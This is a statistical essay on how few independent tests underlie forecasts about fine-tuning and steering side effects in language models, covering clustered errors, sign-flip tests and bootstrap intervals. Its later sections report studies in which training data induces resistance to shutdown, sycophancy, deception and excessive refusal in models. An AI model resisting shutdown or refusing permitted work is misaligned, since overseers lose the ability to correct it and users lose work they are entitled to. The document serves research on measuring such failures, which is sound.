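These distances may be a poor way to estimate correlations between hits, because they were at most weakly related to shared errors in one test. Tieman and Markou measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer, using 30 models and ten benchmarks. After they controlled for the models' accuracy, PhyloLM distance had a rank correlation of 0.02 with shared wrong answers (95% interval −0.04 to 0.07). A useful distance measure would have a clearly negative correlation. When they also removed each model's general tendency to share errors, the correlation became −0.09, with an interval that just excluded zero.

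Their own measure did better in that second analysis, with a correlation of −0.27 with shared errors when PhyloLM distance was held fixed. The measure is based on how much better two models' responses compress together than apart, after allowing for length and character frequency.

The comparison is a weak test of ancestry. Tieman and Markou could reach the models only through chat services, where the first four characters are mostly the opening of a reply, so the distances may have captured descent poorly. Shared wrong answers also differ from shared responses to fine-tuning, since two models could make different mistakes in arithmetic but lose their refusals in the same way. Still, the result does not support putting PhyloLM distances from chat models into the formula for correlation. Where developers have published a model's parentage, that record is a better basis for grouping, and λ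 has to be estimated from how often the fine-tunes of near and distant relatives have moved together.

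## What can be concluded from only a few independent groups?

Twelve calls may cover only three or four base models. The clustered standard error is meant for many more groups than that, and with so few it tends to be too small.

### Why the error bars come out too narrow

Cameron and Miller give two reasons. The first is that the formula measures each cluster's deviation from the average of the clusters in the record, which lies closer to them than the true hit rate does. With G clusters of equal size, the estimated variance averages only (G − 1)/G of the true variance. Multiplying the estimate by G/(G − 1) corrects this. For the forecaster who got 3, 3, 3 and 0 calls right on four base models, the correction raises the standard error from 21.7 to 25 percentage points.

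The second reason is that the standard error is itself an estimate, and with few clusters it is sometimes far too small by luck. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which makes no allowance for this. Cameron and Miller report simulations in which the true effect was always zero, so a test at the 5% level should have found an effect in 5% of the datasets. It found one more often:

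| Clusters | False positives, usual clustered error | False positives, jackknife error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 11.8% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 20.8% | 13.8% |

The jackknife leaves out each cluster in turn and measures how much the estimate changes. It helps, but does not solve the problem.

Unequal cluster sizes raise the false positive rate further. With ten clusters, the rate was about 12% when all were the same size and 18.3% when half had ten observations and half had fifty. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, therefore reject any fixed minimum number of clusters. They judge that 20 can be enough in very favourable cases and 200 too few in bad ones. They cite a simulation in which one cluster held half the data. The false positive rate rose as the researchers added small clusters, and approached 50% with 201 clusters. A forecaster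 who makes half of all forecasts about fine-tunes of one Llama model has a similar problem, however many other base models the record includes.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) applies the warning to comparisons of language models. It states that with 11 to 20 models, a nominal 5% test gives false positives 8–12% of the time. This range matches the simulated rates for 20 and 10 clusters in the table, so it probably comes from the econometric results rather than a new measurement on language models.

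### Using a t distribution

A common remedy is to replace 1.96 with a larger number from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 3.18 for four clusters. The 95% interval for the record of 3, 3, 3 and 0 then runs from −5% to 155%, which includes every possible success rate. When Bowyer and colleagues compared two models on a few independent questions, the t intervals contained the true difference more often than the usual ones, but they were also too wide to be useful.

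Even with few groups, using the t distribution instead of the normal can prevent many false positives. Suppose a forecaster guesses at random, and the calls on each base model are either all right or all wrong. With six base models, a two-sided test of whether the hit rate is 1/2 gives a false positive 22% of the time with the normal threshold of 1.96, but 3% of the time with the t threshold of 2.57. With four base models, the rate is 12.5% with either the normal or the t threshold. This is because the calls on all four models are right, or all are wrong, one time in eight. The standard error is then zero, so no threshold can prevent the false positive.

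MacKinnon and colleagues explain why theory gives little assurance with only a few clusters. The proof that justifies the t distribution for a fixed number of clusters assumes that they are equally large and that dependence within each one fades quickly as it grows. The second assumption rules out even the simplest case, in which every pair of calls in a cluster has the same correlation ρ.

### The limit set by the number of groups

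A sign-flip test avoids standard errors. For each base model, it computes the number of hits minus the number expected from guessing. If the forecaster is guessing and each call has an even chance, a surplus on any base model is as likely as an equally large deficit. Reversing the sign of any of these differences therefore gives an equally likely record. With G base models, there are 2^G such records, including the real one, and the p-value is the share of them with a total at least as high as the real total.

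For the record of 3, 3, 3 and 0, the differences are 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5. Five of the 16 sign patterns give a total at least as high, so the p-value is 0.31. Treating the twelve calls as independent coin flips would give 0.073.

The best possible result is a surplus on every base model, which only one pattern matches. The p-value is then 1/2^G:

| Base models | Smallest one-sided p-value | Chance that "up" is always right, at 70% per base model |
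|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| 12 | 0.00024 | 0.014 |

A thousand correct forecasts on three base models still give a p-value of 0.125. Getting below 0.05 takes at least five base models, or six for a two-sided test, which doubles the p-value. The last column assumes that "up" is the usual answer and that all fine-tunes of a base model move together. The signs are then no longer symmetric, and it takes nine base models to bring the chance of a perfect record below 0.05.

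The limit is strict because the test assumes nothing about ρ, so it has to allow for calls that always succeed or fail together. A forecaster who can defend a value of ρ may get a much smaller p-value. For twelve hits on four base models, assuming a beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.3 reduces the p-value from 0.063 to 0.0032 with no change in the data.

### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap extends sign-flipping to regression. Cameron and Miller describe the steps, which for a test of whether the hit rate is 1/2 are as follows:

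1. Subtract 1/2 from every result, so that a hit becomes +1/2 and a miss becomes −1/2.
2. Flip a coin for each cluster. If it lands tails, reverse every sign in that cluster, which turns its hits into misses and its misses into hits.
3. Calculate the hit rate and clustered standard error of the new record, and from them a t-statistic (the distance from 1/2 in standard errors).
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of these t-statistics at least as far from zero as the real one.

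The wild bootstrap generates new records with the same number of clusters as the real one, so their standard errors tend to be too small in the same way. Comparing the real result with theirs is therefore fairer than comparing it with a theoretical distribution. Resampling whole clusters instead still produced too many false positives in the simulations Cameron and Miller discuss. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend almost always using some version of the wild bootstrap, at least as a check.

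It is still subject to the sign-flip limit, though. Four clusters have only 16 sign patterns, so 9,999 repetitions just repeat the same 16 records, and the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/16. A perfect record has a standard error of zero and an infinite t-statistic, so a program that counts only strictly larger values would report a p-value of zero, whereas counting ties gives the correct 2/16.

Both the t distribution and the wild bootstrap can fail badly when a comparison depends on very few clusters, even if there are many in total. Suppose a forecaster uses a new method on one base model and an old method on eleven others to compare the methods' hit rates. The estimated hit rate of the new method is the average for its one base model. The deviations from that average sum to zero, so this base model adds nothing to the estimated variance, although it is the main source of uncertainty.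 MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more.

According to *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023), the usual t test then finds far too many effects. The wild bootstrap finds far too few if it imposes the null hypothesis, as in the steps above, and far too many if it does not. Adding more base models that use the old method does not help.

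### A Bayesian estimate and its prior

Bowyer and colleagues tested their hierarchical Bayesian model, the Bayesian version of the beta-binomial, on data simulated in three steps:

1. Draw an overall accuracy θ, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and a number d from an exponential distribution with mean 1.
2. Draw each cluster's accuracy from a beta distribution with mean θ. The larger d is, the more similar the clusters are.
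3. Mark each answer right or wrong according to its cluster's accuracy.

They generated 20,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions.

To calculate an interval, they draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the prior and weight each pair by how probable it makes the observed results. They then resample according to these weights and take the middle 95% of the θ values.

In this model ρ equals 1/(1 + d), so the prior for d is also a prior for ρ. It favours strong correlation, with a median ρ of 0.59. Only 7% of the prior lies below 0.27, the upper bound derived from Chen and colleagues' results for fine-tunes of one model, and about one part in 8,000 lies below 0.1. When Bowyer and colleagues tested the method with a wrong prior for θ, coverage stayed close to the target. But they always drew d from the distribution that the analysis assumed, so they did not test the method with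 a wrong prior for ρ.

With many clusters, the data would largely correct a poor prior. With four they may hardly affect it. If every θ is equally likely beforehand, a perfect record on four base models with three calls each is only 2.6 times as probable at ρ = 1 as at ρ = 0. The interval for the hit rate therefore depends heavily on what we assume about ρ:

| Assumption about ρ | Lower end of the 95% interval, twelve hits on four base models |
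|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.3 | 67% |
| Bowyer and colleagues' prior | 56% |
| 1 | 48% |

Any of these intervals could be reasonable, so a forecaster with a perfect record on four base models should report several of them. The prior matters even more when all twelve calls are on one base model.

### An interval from three training runs

A large number of predictions can obscure how few independent groups they come from, as a study of direction forecasts shows. In *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) tried to predict how a short burst of training would change a model's abilities. They first briefly trained separate copies of the model on four synthetic tasks, such as rewriting symbols, and measured the effect of each on five capabilities. Their main method predicts the direction of change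 from a weighted sum of these four effects. The weights are learned from other model families and depend on whether the next training data will be mathematics, code, science or reading.

Liu and colleagues developed the method on Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models, then tested it on GLM-4-9B, using three training runs with different random seeds and nine checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from each. Combining these with four kinds of training and five capabilities gave 540 predictions, which they froze before doing any of the training they were predicting. Of the 540 changes, 184 were large enough to have a clear direction.

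They scored direction by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of rises and the share of falls that the method called correctly. They calculated it separately for each capability and averaged the results. The average was 0.706 for the first training run, 0.735 for the second, 0.860 for the third, and 0.754 for all three together. Resampling whole runs 10,000 times gave a 95% interval of 0.705 to 0.860.

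The interval's endpoints are almost exactly the lowest and highest of the three scores, which is nearly inevitable with only three runs. Each resample draws three runs with replacement, so the chance that it contains only the lowest-scoring run is (1/3)³, or about 3.7%. That is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at the bottom, and the same applies at the top. The difference between 0.705 and 0.706 could be due to rounding, or to a mixture of runs that scores slightly below the worst single run.

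The range of three independent results contains the population median only 75% of the time, because all three fall on the same side of the median one time in four. A t interval for the average of the three scores runs from 0.56 to 0.97. Liu and colleagues say their own intervals "summarize variation across the three prospective GLM trajectories". That is accurate, but readers may still think a 95% bootstrap interval applies to new runs or new models.

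The comparison with guessing is also less favourable than it looks. Always predicting "up" would normally score a balanced accuracy of 0.5, but it does better here. There were 169 rises and 15 falls, and the scores for each capability are consistent with all the falls being in mathematics and science. If so, always predicting "up" would score 0.5 on each of those two and 1 on each of code and reading, where every clear change was a rise. The fifth capability, general text prediction, had no clear changes, so the average over the other four is 0.75, almost the same as the method's 0.754. Liu and colleagues instead compare the method with predictions based on the model's current abilities, which scored 0.366.

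The misses were also highly correlated. When the next training data was science, the method got the direction wrong for all 28 clear changes. Repeating the training four more times at each checkpoint gave the same direction as the first run, so noise in the outcomes was not the cause. The 28 misses are closer to one mistake than to 28, because every prediction for science used the same four weights, and Liu and colleagues trace the failure to instability in those weights.

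For a claim about new model families, the three runs on GLM count as one group. A second frozen test, on Granite-3.1-8B, adds another. In that test the method scored 0.657 and predictions from current abilities scored 0.654, with an interval for the difference of −6 to +8 points. Even if the method had clearly won on both families, a sign-flip test with two groups could not give a p-value below 0.25.

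Liu and colleagues use a sign-flip test to check whether the best weights differ between the five families they studied. Three runs per family give 15 groups and 32,768 sign patterns, and some of their p-values are as low as 0.00006. Grouping by run makes sense for a question about those five families. They state that the test assumes approximately symmetric errors and does not extend to a wider population of model families.

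## How many independent tests are in a study of steering side effects?

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations as it runs. It requires no training, so a study can make thousands of forecasts about it on only a few models. Steering usually changes other behaviours besides the intended one, and Ong and colleagues tried to forecast these side effects in three models from two families: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

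### From 67 behaviours to thousands of pairs

The study covers 67 behaviours, such as empathy, the use of analogies, and caution about borderline requests. To find the direction for each behaviour, Ong and colleagues wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it, and averaged the difference in the model's activations. They kept a direction only if steering along it changed the intended behaviour. This left 52 directions for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen.

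They then steered each model along each direction at five strengths, generating four answers to each of 96 prompts at each strength. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The side effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is the average slope of j's score as the steering of i gets stronger. Each direction has 66 possible side effects, so there are 3,432 pairs of steered and affected behaviours for each Gemma model and 3,102 for Qwen.

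The forecasts rely on between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model. Ong and colleagues used these to fit a linear map W, which predicts a model's activations a few layers after the point where steering acts. They also fitted a probe r_j for each behaviour, which estimates the judge's score from those later activations. If v_i is the steering direction for behaviour i, the forecast is

effect of i on j ≈ (W v_i) · r_j

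up to a positive scale factor. A positive result means that steering i should raise j, and a negative one that it should lower it. The researchers left out each steered behaviour in turn and forecast its side effects without using any of its own results. They did use the measured effects of the other behaviours to choose one setting of W. They added that step after a version with a fixed setting had lost to a simpler probe on Gemma-3-12B, so these are held-out predictions rather than calls frozen in advance.

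They scored direction on the tenth of side effects that the method predicted would be largest:

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Statistically significant side effects | 1,124 | 1,676 | 1,562 |
| Correct directions, top tenth of predictions | 68% | 78% | 71% |

Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50–58% of the time. Only 18–23% of the flagged effects were also in the top tenth by measured size. The forecast got the direction right for 90–97% of those, which implies about 63%, 72% and 67% on the rest for the three models in order. Nobody can identify the large effects before steering, so the overall figures better indicate how the method would perform in use.

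### A few patterns behind thousands of effects

The side effects of different directions resemble one another. One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each model's table of effects. Steering that makes a model take more initiative also tends to make it give more examples, explain more background, and write less punchy, less minimal answers. Steering towards terseness does the reverse.

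To estimate how many such patterns a table contains, Ong and colleagues use the participation ratio. A standard decomposition splits the table into uncorrelated patterns, with pattern k accounting for a share f_k of the total variance. The participation ratio is

PR = 1 / Σ f_k²

Five equally strong patterns give a ratio of 5, and adding a very weak sixth hardly changes it. After the researchers rescaled the effects so that each measured behaviour had the same spread, the ratio was 4.6 for Gemma-3-4B, 4.8 for Gemma-3-12B and 4.9 for Qwen. The 64% share comes from the table before rescaling, and a pattern that large limits the ratio to at most 1/0.64², or about 2.4. The ratio for the unscaled tables is about 2.3. Some behaviours respond to nearly any steering, and without rescaling they largely determine the ratio.

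When the researchers shuffled the effects, the ratio rose to between 23 and 26. The shuffled figure mostly reflects the size of the table. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that for a table with P rows and Q columns, drawn from a much larger one whose true ratio is R, the measured ratio is approximately

1/PR ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/R

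A 52 by 52 table therefore gives about 26 even if R is unlimited. Correcting the measured 4.6–4.9 with the same rule raises it to only about 6. This correction is rough because the rule assumes that all the quantities are large, but the small size of the table clearly doesn't explain the small number of patterns by itself. Overlap in the list of behaviours doesn't explain it either, because the judge's scores for unsteered answers had 29 to 32 effective dimensions.

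The number of independent hits depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes, but the participation ratio counts only patterns among the outcomes. A ratio of about five therefore doesn't show that the 3,432 tests amount to about five independent ones. The ratio can be far too low. Suppose that a table of 52 steered and 52 measured behaviours contains a single pattern, so that each effect is a number for its row times a number for its column. The participation ratio is 1. Each of the 104 numbers can still be positive or negative, and reversing all of them at once changes nothing, so there are 2^103 possible tables of signs. Someone who knew that there was only one pattern would still have to guess 103 coin flips correctly to get every sign right. The ratio can also be far too high. If one coin flip decides whether a forecaster gives all the right signs or all the wrong ones, the hits are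 perfectly correlated, however many patterns the outcomes have.

Climate scientists use the same formula for weather maps. In *The Effective Number of Spatial Degrees of Freedom of a Time-Varying Field*, Bretherton, Widmann and colleagues (1999) call the result the "number of independently varying spatial patterns". They find that it can help set the degrees of freedom when testing whether one forecast map resembles one observed map. In steering, the equivalent of a map is the full set of side effects from one direction. A ratio near five is therefore a reason not to count the 66 effects of a single direction as 66 independent tests, but it does not give the number of independent tests in a study with about fifty directions.

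Ong and colleagues also respond to the worry that one pattern explains everything. They say that roughly half of the significant side effects remain largely unchanged without it, but their detailed figures are a little weaker. In 43–50% of the significant effects, more than half of the effect lies outside the main pattern, and 80–85% keep their sign without it. The median size of what remains is 0.08 points on Gemma-3-4B, below the 0.10 that the study could typically detect in that model. On the other two models it is 0.14 and 0.13, slightly above what the study could detect.

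So there is more to predict than elaboration. But this does not show how well forecasters predicted the other effects, because the 68–78% accuracy combines effects inside and outside the main pattern. A forecaster who only sorted behaviours by whether they go with fuller or shorter answers could predict many of the signs correctly, in both directions, and do better than always giving the same answer.

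### Resampling whole behaviours

A better way to recount the tests is to measure how much the hit rate varies between steered behaviours. Ong and colleagues did this with a bootstrap that treated each steered behaviour as a cluster. The 95% intervals for the hit rate were 0.63–0.72 for Gemma-3-4B, 0.74–0.82 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.66–0.76 for Qwen. All three exclude the score from always predicting the same sign.

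These intervals imply an effective sample size. For Gemma-3-4B, an interval 9 points wide corresponds to a standard error of about 2.3 points. Estimating a 68% hit rate that precisely would take roughly 400 independent calls. The effective sample size is also about 400 for Gemma-3-12B, and about 300 for Qwen. These numbers are far larger than the number of steered behaviours, so the calls for a given direction do not all succeed or fail together.

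The design effect cannot be computed because Ong and colleagues do not report the number of flagged effects. Guessing that number from the study's design is unreliable, because the number depends on how the effects were counted. If each flagged effect on Gemma-3-4B is an average over all the prompts, there may be about 200 of them, and the design effect would be 0.5. If the six sets of prompts count separately, there may be about 1,300, and the design effect would be about 3.

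Resampling only the steered behaviours leaves out another source of error. Each effect belongs to a row of the table (the steered behaviour) and a column (the measured behaviour), and a poor probe can spoil the forecasts for an entire column. Owen (2007), in *The Pigeonhole Bootstrap*, gives the variance of an average over N entries in such a table as

(ν_A σ_A² + ν_B σ_B² + σ_E²) / N

Here σ_A² is the variance from rows, σ_B² the variance from columns and σ_E² the variance specific to single entries. The multiplier ν_A is the average number of entries that share a row with a given entry, counting the entry itself, and ν_B is the same for columns. Resampling single entries leaves out both multipliers. Owen recommends resampling rows and columns separately and keeping the entries where they cross. This slightly overstates the variance, but the statistician Peter McCullagh had already proved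 that no bootstrap can get it exactly right.

Ong and colleagues resampled the measured behaviours in a separate analysis and got similar intervals, but they did not resample rows and columns together. The two-way formula for the combined error adds the row and column variances and subtracts their overlap. If the two variances are equal, the total is at most twice either one, so the intervals are at most 1.41 times as wide, or about 62–74%, 72–84% and 64–78%. Even these intervals lie above the highest constant-sign score of 58%, so the advantage over a constant answer holds for these three models.

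### A simpler forecast does nearly as well

Predicting the same sign every time is an easy baseline to beat. The cosine similarity between two steering directions is a harder one. It predicts that steering towards one behaviour will raise another if their directions point roughly the same way. Researchers already use this check, and it needs neither a map nor probes.

Cosine similarity has an obvious weakness, because it gives the same forecast for the effect of A on B as for the effect of B on A. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18–26% have opposite signs like this, and cosine similarity has to get one of the two wrong. Its overall accuracy is nevertheless close to that of the new method. For the last row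 of this table, Ong and colleagues compared the methods on effects that both could forecast, with each method choosing its own top tenth:

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, correct directions | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| Raw cosine similarity, correct directions | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Gain in points (95% interval) | 1.4 (−5.7 to 7.6) | 2.3 (−3.7 to 9.8) | 4.1 (−2.7 to 10.2) |

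Every interval includes zero. Averaging the three gains as though the models were independent gives 2.6 points, with an interval from about −1 to 6. For the flagged effects that proved to be large, cosine similarity did better on two of the three models.

The new method has other advantages over cosine similarity. It can make forecasts for behaviours that have no working steering direction, which cosine similarity cannot, and it is better at ranking a direction's side effects from the largest rise to the largest fall. Its average rank correlations with the measured effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosine similarity, and the difference was significant in five of six comparisons. The study therefore supports the method for ranking side effects. It does not establish that the map and probes predict whether a behaviour will rise or fall any better than cosine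 similarity does, which is the claim that a count of hits would test.

### Three models from two families

All these intervals apply to new behaviours in the same three models. To test a claim about language models in general, each model must be treated as one group, and two of the three are Gemma models. Even if the method had performed clearly better on all three, a sign-flip test could not give a one-sided p-value below 0.125, or 0.25 if the two Gemma models count as one group.

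The three results also share the same prompts, list of behaviours and judge. A second judge from the Qwen family agreed closely with the first on a subset of answers, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Agreement with people was less certain, because when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the rank correlation met the study's target of 0.70 for only four.

The elaboration pattern is about equally strong in all three models, which is some evidence that it extends beyond one family. Other findings did not generalise across families. Effects on safety behaviours fall mostly outside the main pattern in the Gemma models, but largely within it in Qwen. Ong and colleagues also fitted a rule on two models to predict how the method's advantage in the third would change with the layer it reads from. The rule worked for Gemma-3-4B but predicted the reverse of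 the true pattern for Qwen.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) reports similar differences from steering 300 features (directions that a separate network had extracted from a model's activations) in each of four models. Simple statistics gathered before steering helped predict how cleanly a feature would steer, but the most useful statistics differed between models. Choosing features by these predictions made steering more consistent and better contained its side effects in GPT-2-small. It clearly improved only consistency in Pythia-70M and only containment in Llama-3.1-8B. Duan concludes that the general procedure transfers between models better than any particular set of predictors.

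Steering methods that worked on a few models have failed on others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One of them, DoLa, contrasts a model's late and early layers to make answers more factual. Its developers had reported results only for the first generation of Llama models. In the retest, DoLa raised the 7B Llama model's score on one measure of truthfulness from 0.26 to 0.32, left Llama 3 8B at 0.32 and lowered Qwen 2 72B from 0.44 to 0.39. A second method is meant to replace worked examples in a prompt with a vector added to the activations. With its default settings, it recovered at least 90% of the accuracy achieved with helpful examples in only 20% of combinations of model and task.

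The failures of these methods show how much steering results can change from one model family to the next. They do not show that the forecasts of Ong and colleagues would fail elsewhere, because the methods try to improve performance rather than forecast side effects. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' size, attention design, vocabulary and other features, and found no clear pattern that explained which models would respond. Without one, there is little basis for deciding which new models the results from two Gemmas and a Qwen should apply to.

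## How many independent tests are in benchmarks that forecast the effects of training data?

Checking a forecast about training data takes more compute than checking one about steering, because it requires a training run. Researchers can create many questions from one run by testing the trained model on many behaviours, and they can reuse one dataset on many models. Both practices make the number of questions in a benchmark larger than the number of separate things it tests.

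### From 426 questions to four sources of data

AlignmentForecastBench, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built, has over 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception, sycophancy and excessive refusal. Each question asks whether fine-tuning one model on one dataset will raise one failure mode by enough to count. The test set contains the five most capable models and nine datasets, and the forecaster learned from neither. Of the 45 possible pairings, Chen and colleagues trained 27 and asked 15 or 16 questions about each:

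| Unit | Number in the test set |
|---|---|
| Questions | 426 |
| Training runs | 27 |
| Datasets | 9 |
| Base models | 5 |
| Sources of data | 4 |

The last row is so small because six of the nine datasets are versions of UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Sycophantic examples make up 10%, 25% and 50% of three versions, and the other three have none added. The remaining three datasets contain sycophantic business advice, deliberately poor coding help, and accurate answers to health questions. They account for at most 15 of the training runs, so at least 12 runs used UltraChat. Even the four sources may overlap. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues mixed sycophantic examples from the business dataset into UltraChat, and the benchmark may have used the same examples.

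Their best forecaster starts with an AI agent that reads the dataset and reports what is wrong with it. A second model then scores how coherently the data pushes towards each failure mode. A logistic regression combines four numbers into a probability:

- how often the failure mode rose in the training runs it learned from
- the dataset's score for that failure mode
- the dataset's highest score for any failure mode
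- how often the base model showed the failure mode before fine-tuning

The forecaster's AUROC is 0.801, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This means that if we randomly pick one question where the failure mode rose and one where it did not, there is an 80.1% chance that the forecaster gives the first a higher probability. On a version of the test set with equal numbers of rises and non-rises, it was right 69.7% of the time, while always giving the same answer would score 50%. When Chen and colleagues asked two leading models directly, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% on this version and Fable 5 scored 51.0%.

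The forecaster also beat two majority-vote baselines. One predicted a rise if the failure mode had risen in most of the weaker models trained on the same dataset. The other did not use the dataset and predicted a rise if the failure mode had risen in most of the training questions, which amounts to a constant-direction baseline for each failure mode.

Only the last of the four numbers depends on the base model, and the regression gives it little weight (−0.19, compared with 2.40 for the dataset's highest score). So the forecaster makes nearly the same forecast for all five models on a given dataset and failure mode. If the outcomes also tend to agree across models, the hits will be strongly correlated.

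The variance analysis discussed earlier suggests that different models trained on the same dataset tend to have similar outcomes, since it attributed 33% of the variance in outcomes to the dataset and 19% to the model. Part of this gap comes from the method, which fits a separate average for each pairing of dataset and failure mode, and for each pairing of model and failure mode. Because there are 20 datasets but only 12 models, the analysis would attribute about 13% of the variance to the dataset and 8% to the model even if outcomes were purely random. A standard correction reduces the shares to roughly 26% and 15%, so the dataset still explains much more of the variance than the model.

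The dataset is therefore a better cluster than the question or the training run, and the source of the data is better still. With four sources, a sign-flip test cannot give a p-value below 0.063, however many questions each source provides.

### What reading the data adds

Chen and colleagues also measured how much each part of the forecaster contributes. They calculated the AUROC over all questions, among questions about the same failure mode, and among questions about the same dataset. These versions learned from slightly less data, so the full forecaster scores 0.797 instead of 0.801:

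| Information used | All questions | Same failure mode | Same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the failure mode usually rises | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| The above and the base model's rate before fine-tuning | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| All four numbers, including scores from reading the data | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.841 |

A forecast based only on how often each failure mode usually rises, without looking at the dataset or the model, reaches an AUROC of 0.713. None of the 17 leading models that forecast without special training exceeded 0.653.

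Reading the data adds about 0.06 overall. The whole gain comes from comparing different fine-tunes on the same failure mode, which in this test set means comparing nine datasets from four sources. Reading the data does not help predict which failure modes a given dataset will raise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is, with a weak correction for the model.

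### Error bars for related questions

Chen and colleagues report a standard error of about 0.027 for the AUROC. They calculated it by resampling the 426 questions one at a time, which treats the questions as independent.

They did group by dataset when they tested the regression's coefficients on its 2,336 training questions. The coefficient for how often a failure mode usually rises had a p-value below 10⁻⁴³ before grouping and 2 × 10⁻⁶ afterwards. That p-value is still very strong evidence, but the change implies that the coefficient's standard error nearly tripled. Grouping also raised the p-value for the base model's prior rate, the only input specific to the model, from 0.003 to 0.086, which is not statistically significant.

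They report no clustered standard error for the AUROC itself, but another of their analyses suggests its likely size. They repeated the procedure on 200 random splits of the benchmark, each with different models and datasets held out, and the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. If those figures are the 5th and 95th percentiles, as their chart shows, the standard deviation is about 0.058. This is just over twice the reported standard error, and would make the 426 questions worth about 90 independent ones. The estimate is rough because the random test sets differ from the main one in size as well as content.

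An AUROC of 0.71 is still far above 0.5, so the finding that the forecaster beats guessing holds after the recount. This finding draws on much more than the main test set, because the random divisions cover all 32 datasets, which come from up to 18 sources. But Chen and colleagues held out datasets rather than sources, so the forecaster could learn from one version of UltraChat and be tested on another. The evidence that it can rank datasets from entirely new sources is therefore weaker than it would be from 426 independent questions.

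Accounting for clustering changed the conclusion of another experiment in the same paper. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the result, and had another model probe it in 1,500 conversations, covering 100 scenarios for each of 15 failure modes. Grouping the conversations by failure mode made the intervals 2.6 to 3.3 times as wide, so the 1,500 conversations provided about as much information as 140 to 220 independent ones. The implied correlation within a failure mode is only 0.06 to 0.10, but it has a large effect because each cluster contains 100 conversations.

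Before the correction, fine-tuning seemed to make GPT-4.1's behaviour more concerning. After the correction, the interval for the change included zero for every version of the dataset. For the filtered version, the change was +0.09 on a ten-point scale, with an interval from −0.20 to +0.40. Chen and colleagues therefore do not claim that filtering the data is better than leaving it alone.

### An answer that is usually right

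*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) introduces DSSE-1, a far more varied collection of 6,575 small datasets. Training Qwen3-1.7B on any one of them increases one of eight target behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, speaking as if from the nineteenth century or favouring academic careers. Many of the datasets look harmless. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

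To test whether people could predict these effects, the study recruited 25 machine-learning researchers and excluded four who failed an attention check. The remaining 21 each read eight datasets and chose which of eight behaviours each dataset would induce. This produced 168 predictions across 64 datasets, with eight datasets for each target behaviour. The task differs from forecasting a direction because the researchers knew that some behaviour would rise and had to say which.

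After the study, Ye and colleagues found that most datasets induce several behaviours. They retrained Qwen3-1.7B twice on each of the 64 datasets and accepted as correct any behaviour that rose in both runs, as well as the original target. A behaviour counted as risen if its score exceeded the upper end of the 95% interval for the untrained model and at least three responses showed it. This rule accepts an average of about four of the eight answers per dataset, so random choices are right about half the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol at a very high effort setting 86%.

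However, 43 of the 64 datasets induced resistance to shutdown. Someone who gave that answer every time, without reading anything, would be right at least 67% of the time:

| Forecaster | Any induced behaviour accepted | Only the target accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 12.5% |
| "Resisting shutdown" every time | 67% or slightly more | 12.5% |
| 21 researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

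The figure could be slightly above 67% because the rule accepts the original target even if the effect did not reappear in both retraining runs.

The researchers could not have used this simple rule because they had no way of knowing which answer was so common, so it is not a fair baseline for them. Someone who picked one behaviour at random and always chose it would be right half the time on average. But the 67% shows that accuracy under this scoring rule can come from a preference for one answer rather than from reading the data.

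GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have benefited from such a preference. It made 192 predictions, three for each dataset. It named the target in 110 of them and resistance to shutdown in 64 of the other 82. The scoring rule accepted 44 of those 64 answers, but only 12 that named any other non-target behaviour.

These 44 successes probably have a shared cause. Ye and colleagues believe that training on their datasets makes the small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it previously answered with a disclaimer or a stock refusal. If so, the 44 correct answers mostly reflect one fact about the model.

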